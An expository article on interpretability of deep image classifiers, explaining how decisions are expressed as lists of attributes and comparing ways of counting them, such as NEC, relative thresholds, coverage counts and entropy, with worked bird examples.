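# How many attributes a person must inspect to understand one decision of a deep classifier

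## Explaining one decision by a list of attributes

A deep image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as one of 200 bird species. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The layers between the photograph and the output are called hidden layers. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score, and the classifier's decision is the class with the highest score.

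Anyone who has the weights can print out this whole computation, but a person cannot tell from it why the classifier made its decision. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) splits a classifier into its hidden layers and its final linear layer, and notes that the final layer alone can easily have millions of weights acting on thousands of hidden values. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that the single neurons that produce these values often respond to several unrelated things, so a high value does not establish what the network detected.

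An explanation by attributes replaces those numbers with a list of the attributes behind a decision and how much each one counted for or against it. An attribute is a unit that a person can look at and judge, such as "red crown" or "striped wing". Many papers call it a concept or a feature.

### The sum behind the list

Most of these methods share one piece of arithmetic. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, write it out for FLINT, their system for training a classifier together with a second network that explains it. The explaining network has a dictionary, the whole set of attributes it can draw on. For a given photograph it computes an activation for every attribute in the dictionary, a number for how strongly it detects that attribute there. Each attribute also has one weight per class. Activation times weight gives the attribute's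 contribution to the class, and the contributions add up to the class score:

score of class c = (activation of attribute 1 × its weight for c) + (activation of attribute 2 × its weight for c) + …

An invented bird classifier is scoring the class "woodpecker". "Red crown" has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 2.0, so it contributes 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.0. "Striped wing" has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8, so it adds 1.2. "Webbed feet" has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −1.0, so it subtracts 0.5. "Long bill" has the largest weight, 3.0, but a leaf hides the bill, so its activation and contribution are both zero. The contributions sum to a score of 4.7. An attribute's weight describes the class and its activation describes the photograph, so only their product measures its effect on this decision. Parekh and colleagues divide each contribution by the largest absolute contribution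 for the same input and call the result relevance: 1.0 for the crown, 0.3 for the wing and −0.125 for the feet.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why a plain linear model is easier to read than a network: its inputs correspond to things someone has observed, each weight has a sign and a size, and the terms add up without interacting. The third reason matters most for a list of attributes. If a red crown counted only when a striped wing was also present, nobody could judge one attribute without the other, and the number of attributes would be a poor guide to how much work the list takes to read.

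Real lists are longer than the woodpecker's. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a scene classifier's decision "bedroom" as a sum over 37 attributes, from bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3) and sofa (−1.3) down to flower (−0.1). Each attribute is either present or absent, so it contributes its full weight or nothing.

Methods differ on whether an attribute's absence can count as evidence. FLINT's activations are never negative, and an attribute it does not detect drops out of the sum. De Santis and colleagues allow negative activations and print such attributes as "NOT" followed by the name, so a reader also has to check for things that are not in the picture. For example, the missing webbed feet could add to the woodpecker's score, because a negative activation times a negative weight is positive.

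### One photograph or a whole class

A list of attributes for one photograph is a local explanation. A class-level (or global) explanation describes the attributes the classifier uses to recognize a class. De Santis and colleagues give examples of both from the same kind of model. At class level, "modem" and "radio" share attributes related to ports, switches and antennas, and the weights distinguish them mainly by indicator lights for the modem and control knobs for the radio. Their single-image example is a skin lesion that the model wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma. The attribute "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" contributed to this error, and when they set its activation to zero, the model chose the correct class. The class-level weights could not have revealed the error, because it came from what the model detected in this one image.

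Class-level lists come from reading the weights directly or from averaging over images. Parekh and colleagues compute the mean relevance of each attribute over all training images that the model assigns to a class.

The list of attributes for a class can be longer than the list for one decision. De Santis and colleagues give the example of the pineapple class, which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. The class needs attributes for both situations, but each photograph needs only some of them. If a class has just five non-zero weights, no decision for that class can rest on more than five attributes, so the count per class is mostly useful as an upper limit on the count for a single decision.

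### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be explained

Post-hoc methods fit an explanation to a classifier that has already been trained. For the bedroom example, Ramaswamy and colleagues collected images in which people had already labelled the objects, ran the classifier on them, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the object labels, with a penalty that favours fewer attributes. The classifier's accuracy is unaffected because nothing in it changes. The weakness is that the fit does not use the network's internal computation. When they kept the same classifier and method but swapped one set of labelled images for another, the top five attributes for "bedroom" changed from bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind to bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes.

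By-design methods build the attributes into the classifier. The best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a function f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into scores for named attributes and f predicts the class from those scores alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls g the concept encoder and f the classifier head. For birds, Koh and colleagues trained g on 112 annotated attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and made f a single linear layer over 200 species, so each decision is a sum of the kind above. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, they used ten clinical findings, but f was a small three-layer network, so a bottleneck does not guarantee a list of products.

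A radiologist who sees that a bottleneck model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one score and see how the grade changes. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On birds, the bottleneck model trained jointly on attributes and species misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knees, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate.

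Self-explaining neural networks (SENN), the design of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, do without a fixed table of weights. One network computes the attributes h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) and another computes the weights from the same input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

If the weights may change arbitrarily from one image to the next, θ can contain any network, and the SENN paper acknowledges that the formula would then be no more interpretable than that network. SENN therefore adds a training penalty on the gap between the gradient of the output and the gradient that the formula would have if the weights were constant. Where the gap is small, the model behaves like a linear model near the given input, and its weights can be interpreted as they would be in a linear model, though only near that input. SENN learns its attributes without human labels and shows each one through a few training images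 that activate it strongly. The formal definition also requires that "k is small", but leaves the number of attributes to the application.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building models this way because an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, one that is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. They note that researchers once made this claim about attention weights (the numbers by which a language model weighs the words of its input) before later work cast doubt on it.

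In a concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer, the attributes' contributions add up to the class score, so a person can inspect the step from attributes to class. But the step from pixels to attributes is another deep network. De Santis and colleagues say that all such models are limited by the lack of a systematic way to tell whether a model learned an attribute as intended or learned something correlated with it.

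### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model predicts the true label. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the explaining model and the explained model predict the same class. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the decision.

An explaining model can match a classifier's output on every test image without using the same attributes. Suppose a classifier outputs "woodpecker" exactly when it detects a red crown, and a separate explaining model outputs "woodpecker" exactly when it detects a bird feeder. In the test set of 1,000 photographs, it happens that every red-crowned bird sits at a feeder and no other bird does. The two models therefore agree on all 1,000 images, and fidelity is 100%. Both misclassify the 100 photographs of red-crowned finches, so both have an accuracy of 90%. Yet the explanation given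 to a person is "feeder", which played no part in the classifier's decision. Painting the feeder out of a photograph would leave the classifier's score unchanged but flip the explaining model's prediction.

Rudin describes the same failure in criminal justice. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so an explaining model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this error about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in the US justice system. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In Rudin's view, COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

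Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption people make when they infer shared reasoning from matching predictions, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Half of this assumption is useful, because if the explaining model predicts a different class from the classifier, its list cannot be the right account of that decision. Matching predictions prove much less, as the feeder example shows. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will always be faithful, and they prefer to measure how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

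*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to how often real models agree for different reasons. It gave eleven language models, none newer than 2025, yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the odds of the answer. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the odds themselves and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The gap narrowed when the comparison took the correct answer into account, and reversed where both models were right, so part of it comes from models getting the answer right. These results make the feeder case look less contrived, but the figures should not be carried over to models that explain a classifier, because the models tested were not image classifiers and none had been trained to imitate another.

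Fidelity and accuracy can also differ. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and an explaining model agrees with it on 95%, the explaining model's own accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether its disagreements introduce errors or correct them. Models with similar accuracy can also disagree. FLINT's two networks were 84.5% and 84.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 image set but disagreed on 6.8% of the images. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a larger gap between fidelity and accuracy in a small regression test on medical insurance costs. A linear model fitted to a neural network's outputs explained 92% of their variance but only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

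Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" differently, so readers have to check what each one means by them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats the two as synonyms. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "fidelity" to mean how well the attributes preserve the relevant information in the input. Parekh and colleagues reserve "fidelity" for agreement between predictions, and they admit that FLINT cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the explaining network shares the classifier's hidden layers but has a different final part. For anyone who puts faithfulness first, they suggest letting the explaining network make the decisions.

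Parekh and colleagues want the explanation for any given input to use a small number of attributes, which should make it easier to understand "due to fewer attributes to be analyzed". They call this property conciseness. A low count does not prove quality, since the model that relied on a feeder needed only one attribute. It is also not obvious where a list can stop. In the bedroom example, fourteen of the 37 weights have an absolute value of 0.3 or less and individually look safe to ignore, but together they come to 3.3, compared with 4.2 for the bed.

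## What counts as one attribute

The bedroom list has 37 entries because its unit is the labelled object, and a different unit would give a different number for the same decision. To compare fidelity, Parekh and colleagues ran LIME and VIBI, two post-hoc methods that explain a decision by selecting small square patches of the image. They set LIME to select 40 patches of 2 × 2 pixels and VIBI to select 20 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. VIBI's explanation has half as many patches but covers 320 pixels, compared with 160 for LIME's. Neither patch count is comparable to a count of FLINT's attributes, because a patch is a location in one image, while an attribute is a pattern that can appear anywhere in any image.

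The table describes the woodpecker photograph from the previous section in five units, assuming that the photograph measures 224 × 224 pixels and that the crown and the wing decided the class. The row for words is for a hypothetical classifier that reads a caption.

| Unit | The woodpecker in that unit | What it takes to judge one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 2,000 of 50,176 pixels marked | A single pixel has a colour but no meaning, so the reader must first group pixels into shapes |
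| Image region | 4 of 49 squares marked, two on the head and two on the wing | Look at the square and guess whether the colour, the shape or the background mattered |
| Word | 4 of 10 words marked in "a bird with a red crown and a striped wing" | Read the word, although "red" means little without "crown" |
| Learned feature | Numbers 17 and 62 active | Study example images to find out what the number stands for |
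| Named concept | "Red crown" and "striped wing" | Find it in the photograph |

The same evidence counts as 2,000, 4, 4, 2 or 2 units. The last two rows have equal counts but require very different amounts of effort, because a reader can check "red crown" at once but must first work out what "number 17" refers to.

### Inspecting an attribute that has no name

FLINT's attributes are unnamed, so a person looks at pictures to find out what each one detects. Parekh and colleagues select these pictures separately for each class in which the attribute matters, starting with the three training images of that class that activate it most strongly. These images are often not enough to identify what the attribute detects. For example, one attribute learned on CIFAR-10 responded most strongly to white dogs, but the photographs alone do not show which part of the dog it responds to.

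They therefore synthesise a second picture from each training image. They scale the image's pixel values down to 30% or 40%, then adjust the pixels over 300 steps to raise the attribute's activation, with penalties that keep the picture smooth and its values within range. This makes whatever the attribute responds to more prominent, which for the white dogs was the area around the eyes and nose.

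Each pair of class and attribute thus comes with six pictures, so a newcomer may have to study thirty to understand an explanation that uses five unnamed attributes. Someone who has already studied the attributes of a class can reuse that knowledge on the next photograph. For a single decision, Parekh and colleagues synthesise only one picture per attribute, starting from the photograph itself, and they call the class-level pictures helpful at that point but not essential. A person auditing the whole model on CIFAR-10 would have 192 pictures to inspect, because 32 pairs of class and attribute had a mean relevance above 0.2.

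What a person learns about an attribute in one class may not carry over to another. In a model trained on hand-drawn sketches, one attribute mattered for both "dog" and "lion", but it picked out the ears and mouth in dogs and the mane in lions.

People can make sense of such pictures, at least with help. Parekh and colleagues showed 20 respondents the pictures for ten attributes of the sketch model, each with a written description, and made four of the descriptions wrong on purpose. Respondents accepted the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. But most respondents had a master's degree or more in a field close to computer science, and they only had to check a description someone else had written, which is presumably easier than writing one from the pictures alone.

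Each attribute can also become harder to understand while the number of attributes stays low. FLINT's training includes a penalty that pushes the attributes to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. When Parekh and colleagues removed the penalty, the explanations remained concise, but most attributes no longer showed any consistent pattern in their pictures. The researchers judged this by eye and give no figure for it.

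### Several things under one attribute

A list of attributes may also be short because each attribute covers a lot. The supplement to the FLINT paper tests this by shrinking the dictionary. On handwritten digits, fidelity was 98.8% with 25 attributes, 97.5% with eight and 87.4% with four. Explanations from the smallest dictionary list at most four attributes, but each attribute served too many of the ten digits, and its pictures mixed different patterns. On the sketches, which also have ten classes, fidelity fell from 90.8% with 24 attributes to 19.5% with four. Parekh and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest dictionary beyond which fidelity hardly improves. They admit that the upper limit is subjective and depends on how many attributes a user can keep track of.

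Naming features reveals this packing. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, labelled the learned features of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. An annotator looked at images that activated each feature and freely described what they had in common. The annotator then merged labels that meant the same thing and split labels that covered different things. Finally, the annotator gave each feature every revised label that applied, and repeated the revision and relabelling to refine the result.

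Kuwajima and colleagues' explanations each list at most three features. For a photograph of a sorrel horse, the first feature is labelled "animal legs", the second "human legs, animal legs or beige" and the third "animals, furs or brown". The three features have seven labels between them, six of them different. A reader who learns that the third feature was active does not know whether the fur or the colour activated it. "Animal legs" also appears under two features, so a reader could mistake it for two pieces of evidence.

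An obvious remedy is to split such attributes. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, do this to a finished classifier called QPM, which scores each class by adding up the activations of at most five attributes. They call the original attributes features and the parts concepts. One of the attributes in their bird model served both gulls and sparrows, and the procedure for splitting it runs as follows:

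1. Collect the training images that belong to the attribute's classes and that the model classifies correctly.
2. For each image, record how much of every channel in the network's earlier layers is active.
3. Compress this record to one number per image, chosen to keep the classes apart.
4. Fit bell curves to the spread of these numbers, with a penalty for every additional curve. If two curves give the best fit, the attribute becomes two.
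5. Assign each class to the part, or parts, into which its images fall. The gulls went to one part, the sparrows to the other, and the parakeet auklet, a seabird, to both.

Splitting turned each attribute into an average of 2.58 on birds and 4.93 on ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 everyday classes. A model with 50 attributes for birds and cars together ended up with about 132. The reader therefore has more attributes to learn, each of them narrower, but no more to inspect for one decision. When the split model computes a class score, it uses only the most active of an attribute's assigned parts, so a score that summed five terms still sums five. The description of a whole class can get longer, because a class such as the auklet draws on two parts of the same attribute.

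The best evidence that the parts are real comes from the model of birds and cars. Some of its attributes applied to both, and the procedure separated the birds from the cars every time, without using any information about which classes were which. Splitting leaves the top prediction unchanged by design, but it also made the model's lower-ranked predictions more sensible. A classifier can output a set of classes large enough to contain the true class in a guaranteed share of cases. For a guarantee of 88% on ImageNet, the sets were 66% as large after splitting, because gull-like evidence no longer raised the scores of sparrows.

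Norrenbrock and colleagues prefer this test to asking whether the parts match human words, because a description in words might merge a black part and a brown part into "dark" while the network keeps them separate. The argument is fair if the aim is to describe the network, but it does not show whether a person can use the parts. Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that judging the splits by eye is very difficult. In one example, it is unclear from the pictures whether the attribute responds to the eyes of all the birds or to something specific to each of two groups.

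The number of concepts found by splitting also depends on the method. With other standard rules for choosing the number of curves, the average on birds ranged from 2.47 to 3.37, and the prediction sets hardly changed. When Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced the network's own activity with image descriptions from a separate vision model, the average rose to 4.26, again with similar prediction sets. They also found an attribute with three parts, two of which served exactly the same classes, so it had effectively split into only two. A figure such as 2.58 concepts per feature is therefore incomplete without the rule that produced it.

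### Yes, 0.74 or 38

Even a named attribute can be easier or harder to understand, depending on how it is expressed. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for fitting post-hoc explanations that lets the user choose the form. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues rank a yes or no ("bed: present") as the easiest to understand, a probability ("bed: 0.74") as harder, and a continuous score with no fixed range as the hardest. They assume this ranking and do not test it on readers.

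The premise is plausible. A reader can check "bed: present" by looking, but to check 0.74 they would need some idea of what 0.6 or 0.9 looks like. Readers can't interpret a continuous score without knowing its usual range, and Kuwajima and colleagues show how much ranges differ between features. The most common activation was 0 for one of CaffeNet's features and 38 for another, so a score of 38 would be remarkable for the first and ordinary for the second.

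The easier forms lose information. In explanations of a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's was 0.93 with continuous scores and 4.20 with yes-or-no values. Continuous scores also came closest in the two tasks with more classes. These results are for explanations fitted to the classifier's full output. When explanations were fitted only to the predicted class, the ranking of the forms was inconsistent, and continuous scores were the furthest off for indoor and outdoor scenes. Part of the advantage of continuous scores may come from information leakage, since Ramaswamy and colleagues note that such a score can carry information about things other than the attribute it is named after.

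Changing the form of the attributes also changes which ones appear on the list. For "bedroom", the three largest weights were on bed, building and pillow when the attributes were yes or no, on bulletin board, counter and footbridge when they were probabilities, and on wardrobe, pitcher and flag when they were continuous scores. Across all the settings Ramaswamy and colleagues tried, two explanations of the same scene typically shared only one of their ten most important attributes. Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers removed correlated attributes separately for each form, which left each form with a different pool to choose from. Still, a list of sixteen yes-or-no attributes and a list of sixteen scores differ in which attributes they contain, as well as in how much effort they take to read.

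### Checking that something is absent

In the yes-or-no list for "bedroom", "building" counts against the class, and a reader can check it by finding a building in the photograph. A negated attribute such as "not striped" differs because the reader must check that stripes are absent.

A reader can confirm "striped" at the first stripe, but has to look over the whole bird to confirm "not striped", and can't confirm it if a leaf covers the wing. The difference in effort is small when the attribute has a known place in full view, since one glance there shows whether it is present. The difference is larger for "no building", because a building could be anywhere in the background. It is largest for an unnamed attribute, because the reader must know the pattern well enough to be sure that it appears nowhere. These claims come from reasoning about how people search a picture, and an experiment that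 timed readers could overturn them.

Allowing negation also greatly increases the number of attributes an explanation could list. FLINT, which does not accept absence as evidence, has a dictionary of 180 attributes for birds. If a photograph activates five of them, a method that does accept absence could also list any of the other 175.

Allowing only positive weights, as an older method called IBD does, spares readers the evidence against a class, but it also changes which other attributes are selected. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared explanations with and without this restriction and found that the selected attributes generally did not overlap at all.

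### An attribute that restates the class

Suppose a classifier labels a bird "sparrow" and explains the decision with one attribute, "looks like a sparrow". This explanation is as short as possible, but a person can check it only by deciding whether the bird is a sparrow, which is the decision that needed explaining. A sensible rule is to count an attribute only if a person could judge it without first judging the class. "Red crown" counts, since someone who has never heard of woodpeckers can look for it. "Sparrow-like beak" is borderline because it names a part of the bird to inspect, but only someone who knows sparrows can check it.

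Networks do learn attributes of this kind. When Parekh and colleagues built FLINT's attributes from the last block of layers before the output, only one attribute became active for any image, and each attribute responded to a single class. In a related test on the sketches, they built the attributes from one layer at a time, and the layer nearest the output scored best on the usual measurements. It gave the fewest attributes with a relevance above 0.2 (1.56 on average, against 1.87 and 1.91 for two earlier layers) and the highest fidelity (96.0%). A method tuned only for short lists and high fidelity would therefore tend to produce attributes like "looks like a sparrow". Parekh and colleagues counter this by using earlier layers and adding a training term that rewards the use of many different attributes across images.

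Having fewer attributes than classes also helps, because not every class can then have its own attribute. But Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that an attribute shared by several classes could simply become active whenever any of them seems likely, and so mean "looks like a sparrow, a gull or a wren". They expect training to favour shared parts because these are easier to learn. Splitting attributes can still produce some that serve only one class, as happened on a set of 100 aircraft types. Such an attribute might still detect something a person can check, such as an unusual tail, so someone has to look at the pictures to decide whether to count it.

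## Ways of counting the attributes behind one decision

Papers that agree on what an attribute is can still count 2 attributes or 9 for the same decision, because they differ on which ones to include. An attribute may have a weight for the class but be missing from the photograph. It may be in the photograph but barely change the score, or it may affect only a class the classifier did not choose.

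In the following invented example, a classifier with ten attributes has to choose between "jay" and "magpie", and it chooses "jay".

| Attribute | Activation | Weight for "jay" | Contribution to "jay" | Relevance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wing patch | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Pink body | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Hooked bill | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 12.5% |
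| White rump | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 6.25% |
| Black moustache | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 3.75% |
| Streaked crown | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.25% |
| Broad wings | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.25% |
| Acorn in bill | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Black tail | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| White belly | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The contributions add up to a score of 6.0 for "jay". Their absolute values add up to 8.0, and the last column gives each attribute's share of that total. Only the black tail and the white belly have weights for "magpie" (2.0 and 2.5). They contribute 3.0 and 2.5, so "magpie" scores 5.5, which is lower than the 6.0 for "jay".

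| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights for the class | How many attributes could affect the score of "jay" in some photograph? | 8 |
| Active count | How many attributes affect the score of any class in this photograph? | 9 |
| Relative-threshold count (CNS) | How many attributes matter when compared with the strongest one? | 3 above 0.2 (2 if the sign is kept), 5 above 0.05 |
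| Coverage count (NCC for one class) | How many attributes make up most of the total contribution? | 3 for 80%, 5 for 95% |
| Effective number, from entropy | How many equally strong attributes would be as spread out as these? | About 3.9 |
| Gini index | How unevenly do the contributions fall across the whole dictionary? | 0.705 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

### Counting weights

Designers of concept bottleneck models have kept decisions simple either by using a small dictionary or by using a large one and setting most of the final layer's weights to zero. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, point out that papers taking the second route had no common figure for how sparse their final layers were, so nobody could compare the models fairly. They proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), which works for both designs:

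NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of attribute j for class i. The bracket equals 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. "Jay" has eight non-zero weights and "magpie" has two, so the NEC is (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a user can easily inspect every attribute related to a decision. They train a series of final layers, each with a weaker penalty on the weights than the last, take the one whose NEC is closest to 5, and delete its smallest weights until its NEC is exactly 5. But NEC is an average over classes, so a user of the bird classifier may still have to inspect eight attributes for "jay" even though the classifier meets the target.

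NEC depends only on the weights, so it can be computed without photographs, but it also counts the acorn, which had no effect on this decision. It counts a weight of 0.0001 the same as a weight of 2.0. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures of how far a few numbers dominate a set, and rejects plain counts of non-zero values for this reason. Almost nothing in noisy data is exactly zero, so such a count is useless there. This objection applies fully to activations, but less to the weights of a final layer, because the penalty used in training sets many of them to exactly zero.

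De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the dictionary as well as the explanation. An attribute has no effect unless at least one of its weights is non-zero, so a model cannot use more attributes than it has non-zero weights. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 3 × 5 = 15 non-zero weights, so the whole dictionary can have at most 15 attributes, or fewer if classes share any. A two-class model with a single output has one row of weights, so it can use at most five attributes. This is a problem for a varied class such as their pineapples, which needs more attributes than any one of its photographs.

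How much this matters depends on the number of classes. De Santis and colleagues built dictionaries of 278 attributes for 200 bird species, 2,648 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 73 for seven kinds of skin lesion. An NEC of 5 would allow up to 1,000 attributes for the birds, 5,000 for ImageNet and 35 for the lesions, so only the lesion model would lose attributes, and it would lose more than half. The objection is therefore serious for medical tasks with few classes and fairly weak for the large benchmarks. In those benchmarks, a varied class can also have more than five weights if other classes have fewer. The cap also keeps the description of each class short for someone who audits the whole model, and Srivastava and colleagues use it to limit information leakage.

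### Counting what is active in the photograph

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, count attributes separately for each input. An attribute j counts for input x if

aⱼ(x) ≠ 0 and Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0 for at least one class i,

where aⱼ(x) is its activation. The active count is the number of attributes that meet both conditions, averaged over inputs. In the jay photograph every attribute except the acorn meets them, so the count is nine. Schrodi and colleagues argue that counting weights per class overlooks two things. Some attributes are inactive for a given input, and a classification depends on the attributes of all the classes together.

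The black tail and the white belly support the second argument. A list of contributions to "jay" omits them, so its reader doesn't learn that "magpie" came within half a point of winning. If the black tail's activation had been 1.8 instead of 1.5, "magpie" would have scored 6.1 and won, but the list for "jay" would not have changed.

With many classes, however, the active count far exceeds the number of attributes a person could read. Schrodi and colleagues found that a VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5 had an active count of about 3,019 on ImageNet. The active count can be this high when the NEC is only 5 because an NEC of 5 over 1,000 classes allows 5,000 non-zero weights. That is enough to give nearly every attribute a weight for some class, and the activations in such models are seldom exactly zero.

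Most of those 3,019 attributes don't help explain to a person why a bird was classified as a jay, because they affect classes such as "modem" that were never close to winning. The active count is a good measure of how much of the model is used on one input. For a human reader, counting only the attributes that affect the winning class or its nearest rival would make more sense. That count is also nine for the jay, but only because the example has no third class.

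Like NEC, the active count does not weight attributes by the size of their contributions. The broad wings count as much as the blue wing patch, although the wings supply 1.25% of the total contribution to "jay" and the patch supplies half.

### Leaving out small contributions

The relative-threshold count, which Parekh and colleagues use for FLINT, ignores contributions that are small compared with the largest one:

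CNS(x) = the number of attributes j with |rⱼ(x)| > 1/τ

Here rⱼ(x) is the relevance of attribute j, and τ, a number greater than 1, sets the threshold. A τ of 5 gives a threshold of 0.2. The blue wing patch (1.0), the pink body (0.5) and the hooked bill (0.25 in absolute value) exceed it, so the count is 3. A τ of 20 lowers the threshold to 0.05, which adds the white rump (0.125) and the black moustache (0.075) for a count of 5.

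Parekh and colleagues define the explanation of a decision as the attributes whose signed relevance exceeds the threshold, but they ignore the sign when they count attributes. Their published counts can therefore be higher than the number of attributes in the explanations, but never lower. At a threshold of 0.2, the explanation for the jay contains only the blue wing patch and the pink body, but the count is 3 because it includes the hooked bill. The count seems the better guide. The hooked bill lowered the score of "jay" by one point, twice the margin by which "jay" won, so a reader who never saw it would think the case for "jay" stronger than it was.

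Their wording can also mislead. They call the average count "conciseness" and write that "lower conciseness" means fewer attributes to analyse. A less concise explanation is normally a longer one, so a reader who hasn't seen the formula could rank the methods backwards.

The count depends on the threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For the jay, the count is 3 at a threshold of 0.2, 4 at 0.1, 5 at 0.05 and 7 at 0.02. Hurley and Rickard consider this dependence undesirable in the thresholded counts they examined. Parekh and colleagues plot the average count for a range of thresholds, which is more informative than a single number.

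A relative threshold also doesn't show how much the count leaves out. Suppose one attribute contributes 1.0 and forty others contribute 0.1 each. Only one attribute has a relevance above 0.2, so the decision looks as simple as possible. But the forty attributes that the count ignores contribute 4.0 of the total 5.0, or 80%.

The number of contributing concepts (NCC), from De Santis and colleagues, fixes the share to be covered instead. For one input and one class, let u₍₁₎ be the largest absolute contribution, u₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on through all K attributes. The coverage count is

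the smallest κ for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ × (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍K₎)

Here τ is the share of the total to be covered, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to FLINT's τ. For the jay, 95% of the total is 0.95 × 8.0 = 7.6. Adding the contributions from the largest down gives 4.0, 6.0, 7.0, 7.5 and 7.8, which passes 7.6 at the fifth attribute. Covering 80% requires a sum of 6.4, which takes three attributes. The decision with one large and forty small contributions needs 39 attributes to cover 95%, so it no longer looks simple.

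NCC is the average of this count over all inputs and, in the printed formula, over all classes. "Magpie" needs both of its attributes to reach 95% of its 5.5, so its count is 2. The average for the jay photograph is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, although a person who checks the contributions to "jay" has five attributes to inspect. In a model of 200 bird species, 199 of the 200 counts in each photograph's average belong to species the model did not predict. These counts can lower the average, as "magpie" does, or raise it if those species have many small contributions. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can instead be computed for the predicted class alone, which is closer to what a reader of one explanation has to do. A published NCC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

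An NCC of 5 at 95% means that five attributes make up at least 95% of the total contribution when signs are ignored. De Santis and colleagues say that the five explain at least 95% of the decision, which claims too much because contributions with opposite signs can cancel. For example, if a class has contributions of +10, −10 and +0.5, the two largest make up 98% of the absolute total, so the coverage count is 2. But those two cancel, and the whole score of 0.5 comes from the attribute that was left out. This case is extreme, but milder cancellation is common wherever weights can be negative. Checking whether a shortened list still leads to the same class requires a different calculation, the search for a sufficient set.

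### Measuring spread without a cut-off

Some measures describe how concentrated the contributions are in a few attributes, without using a threshold. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) groups two of them, one based on entropy and one on the Gini index, as measures of how comprehensible an explanation is. It notes their premise that people find sparser explanations more informative because they take less mental effort.

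Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, devised the entropy measure for input features such as pixels, but it works for attributes too. They divide each absolute contribution by the total to get a share pⱼ, and they define complexity as the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The entropy is 0 if one attribute supplies everything, and it is highest if all attributes contribute equally. It is not yet a count, but raising e to the power of H turns it into one. If m attributes contribute equally, H equals ln m, and e to that power is m. The result is the effective number of attributes. For the jay, the seven non-zero shares give

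H = 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.173 + 0.123 + 0.055 + 0.055 ≈ 1.36

and e to the power of 1.36 is about 3.9. The contributions are as spread out as those of roughly four equally strong attributes. For the decision with one large and forty small contributions, the effective number is about 31.5.

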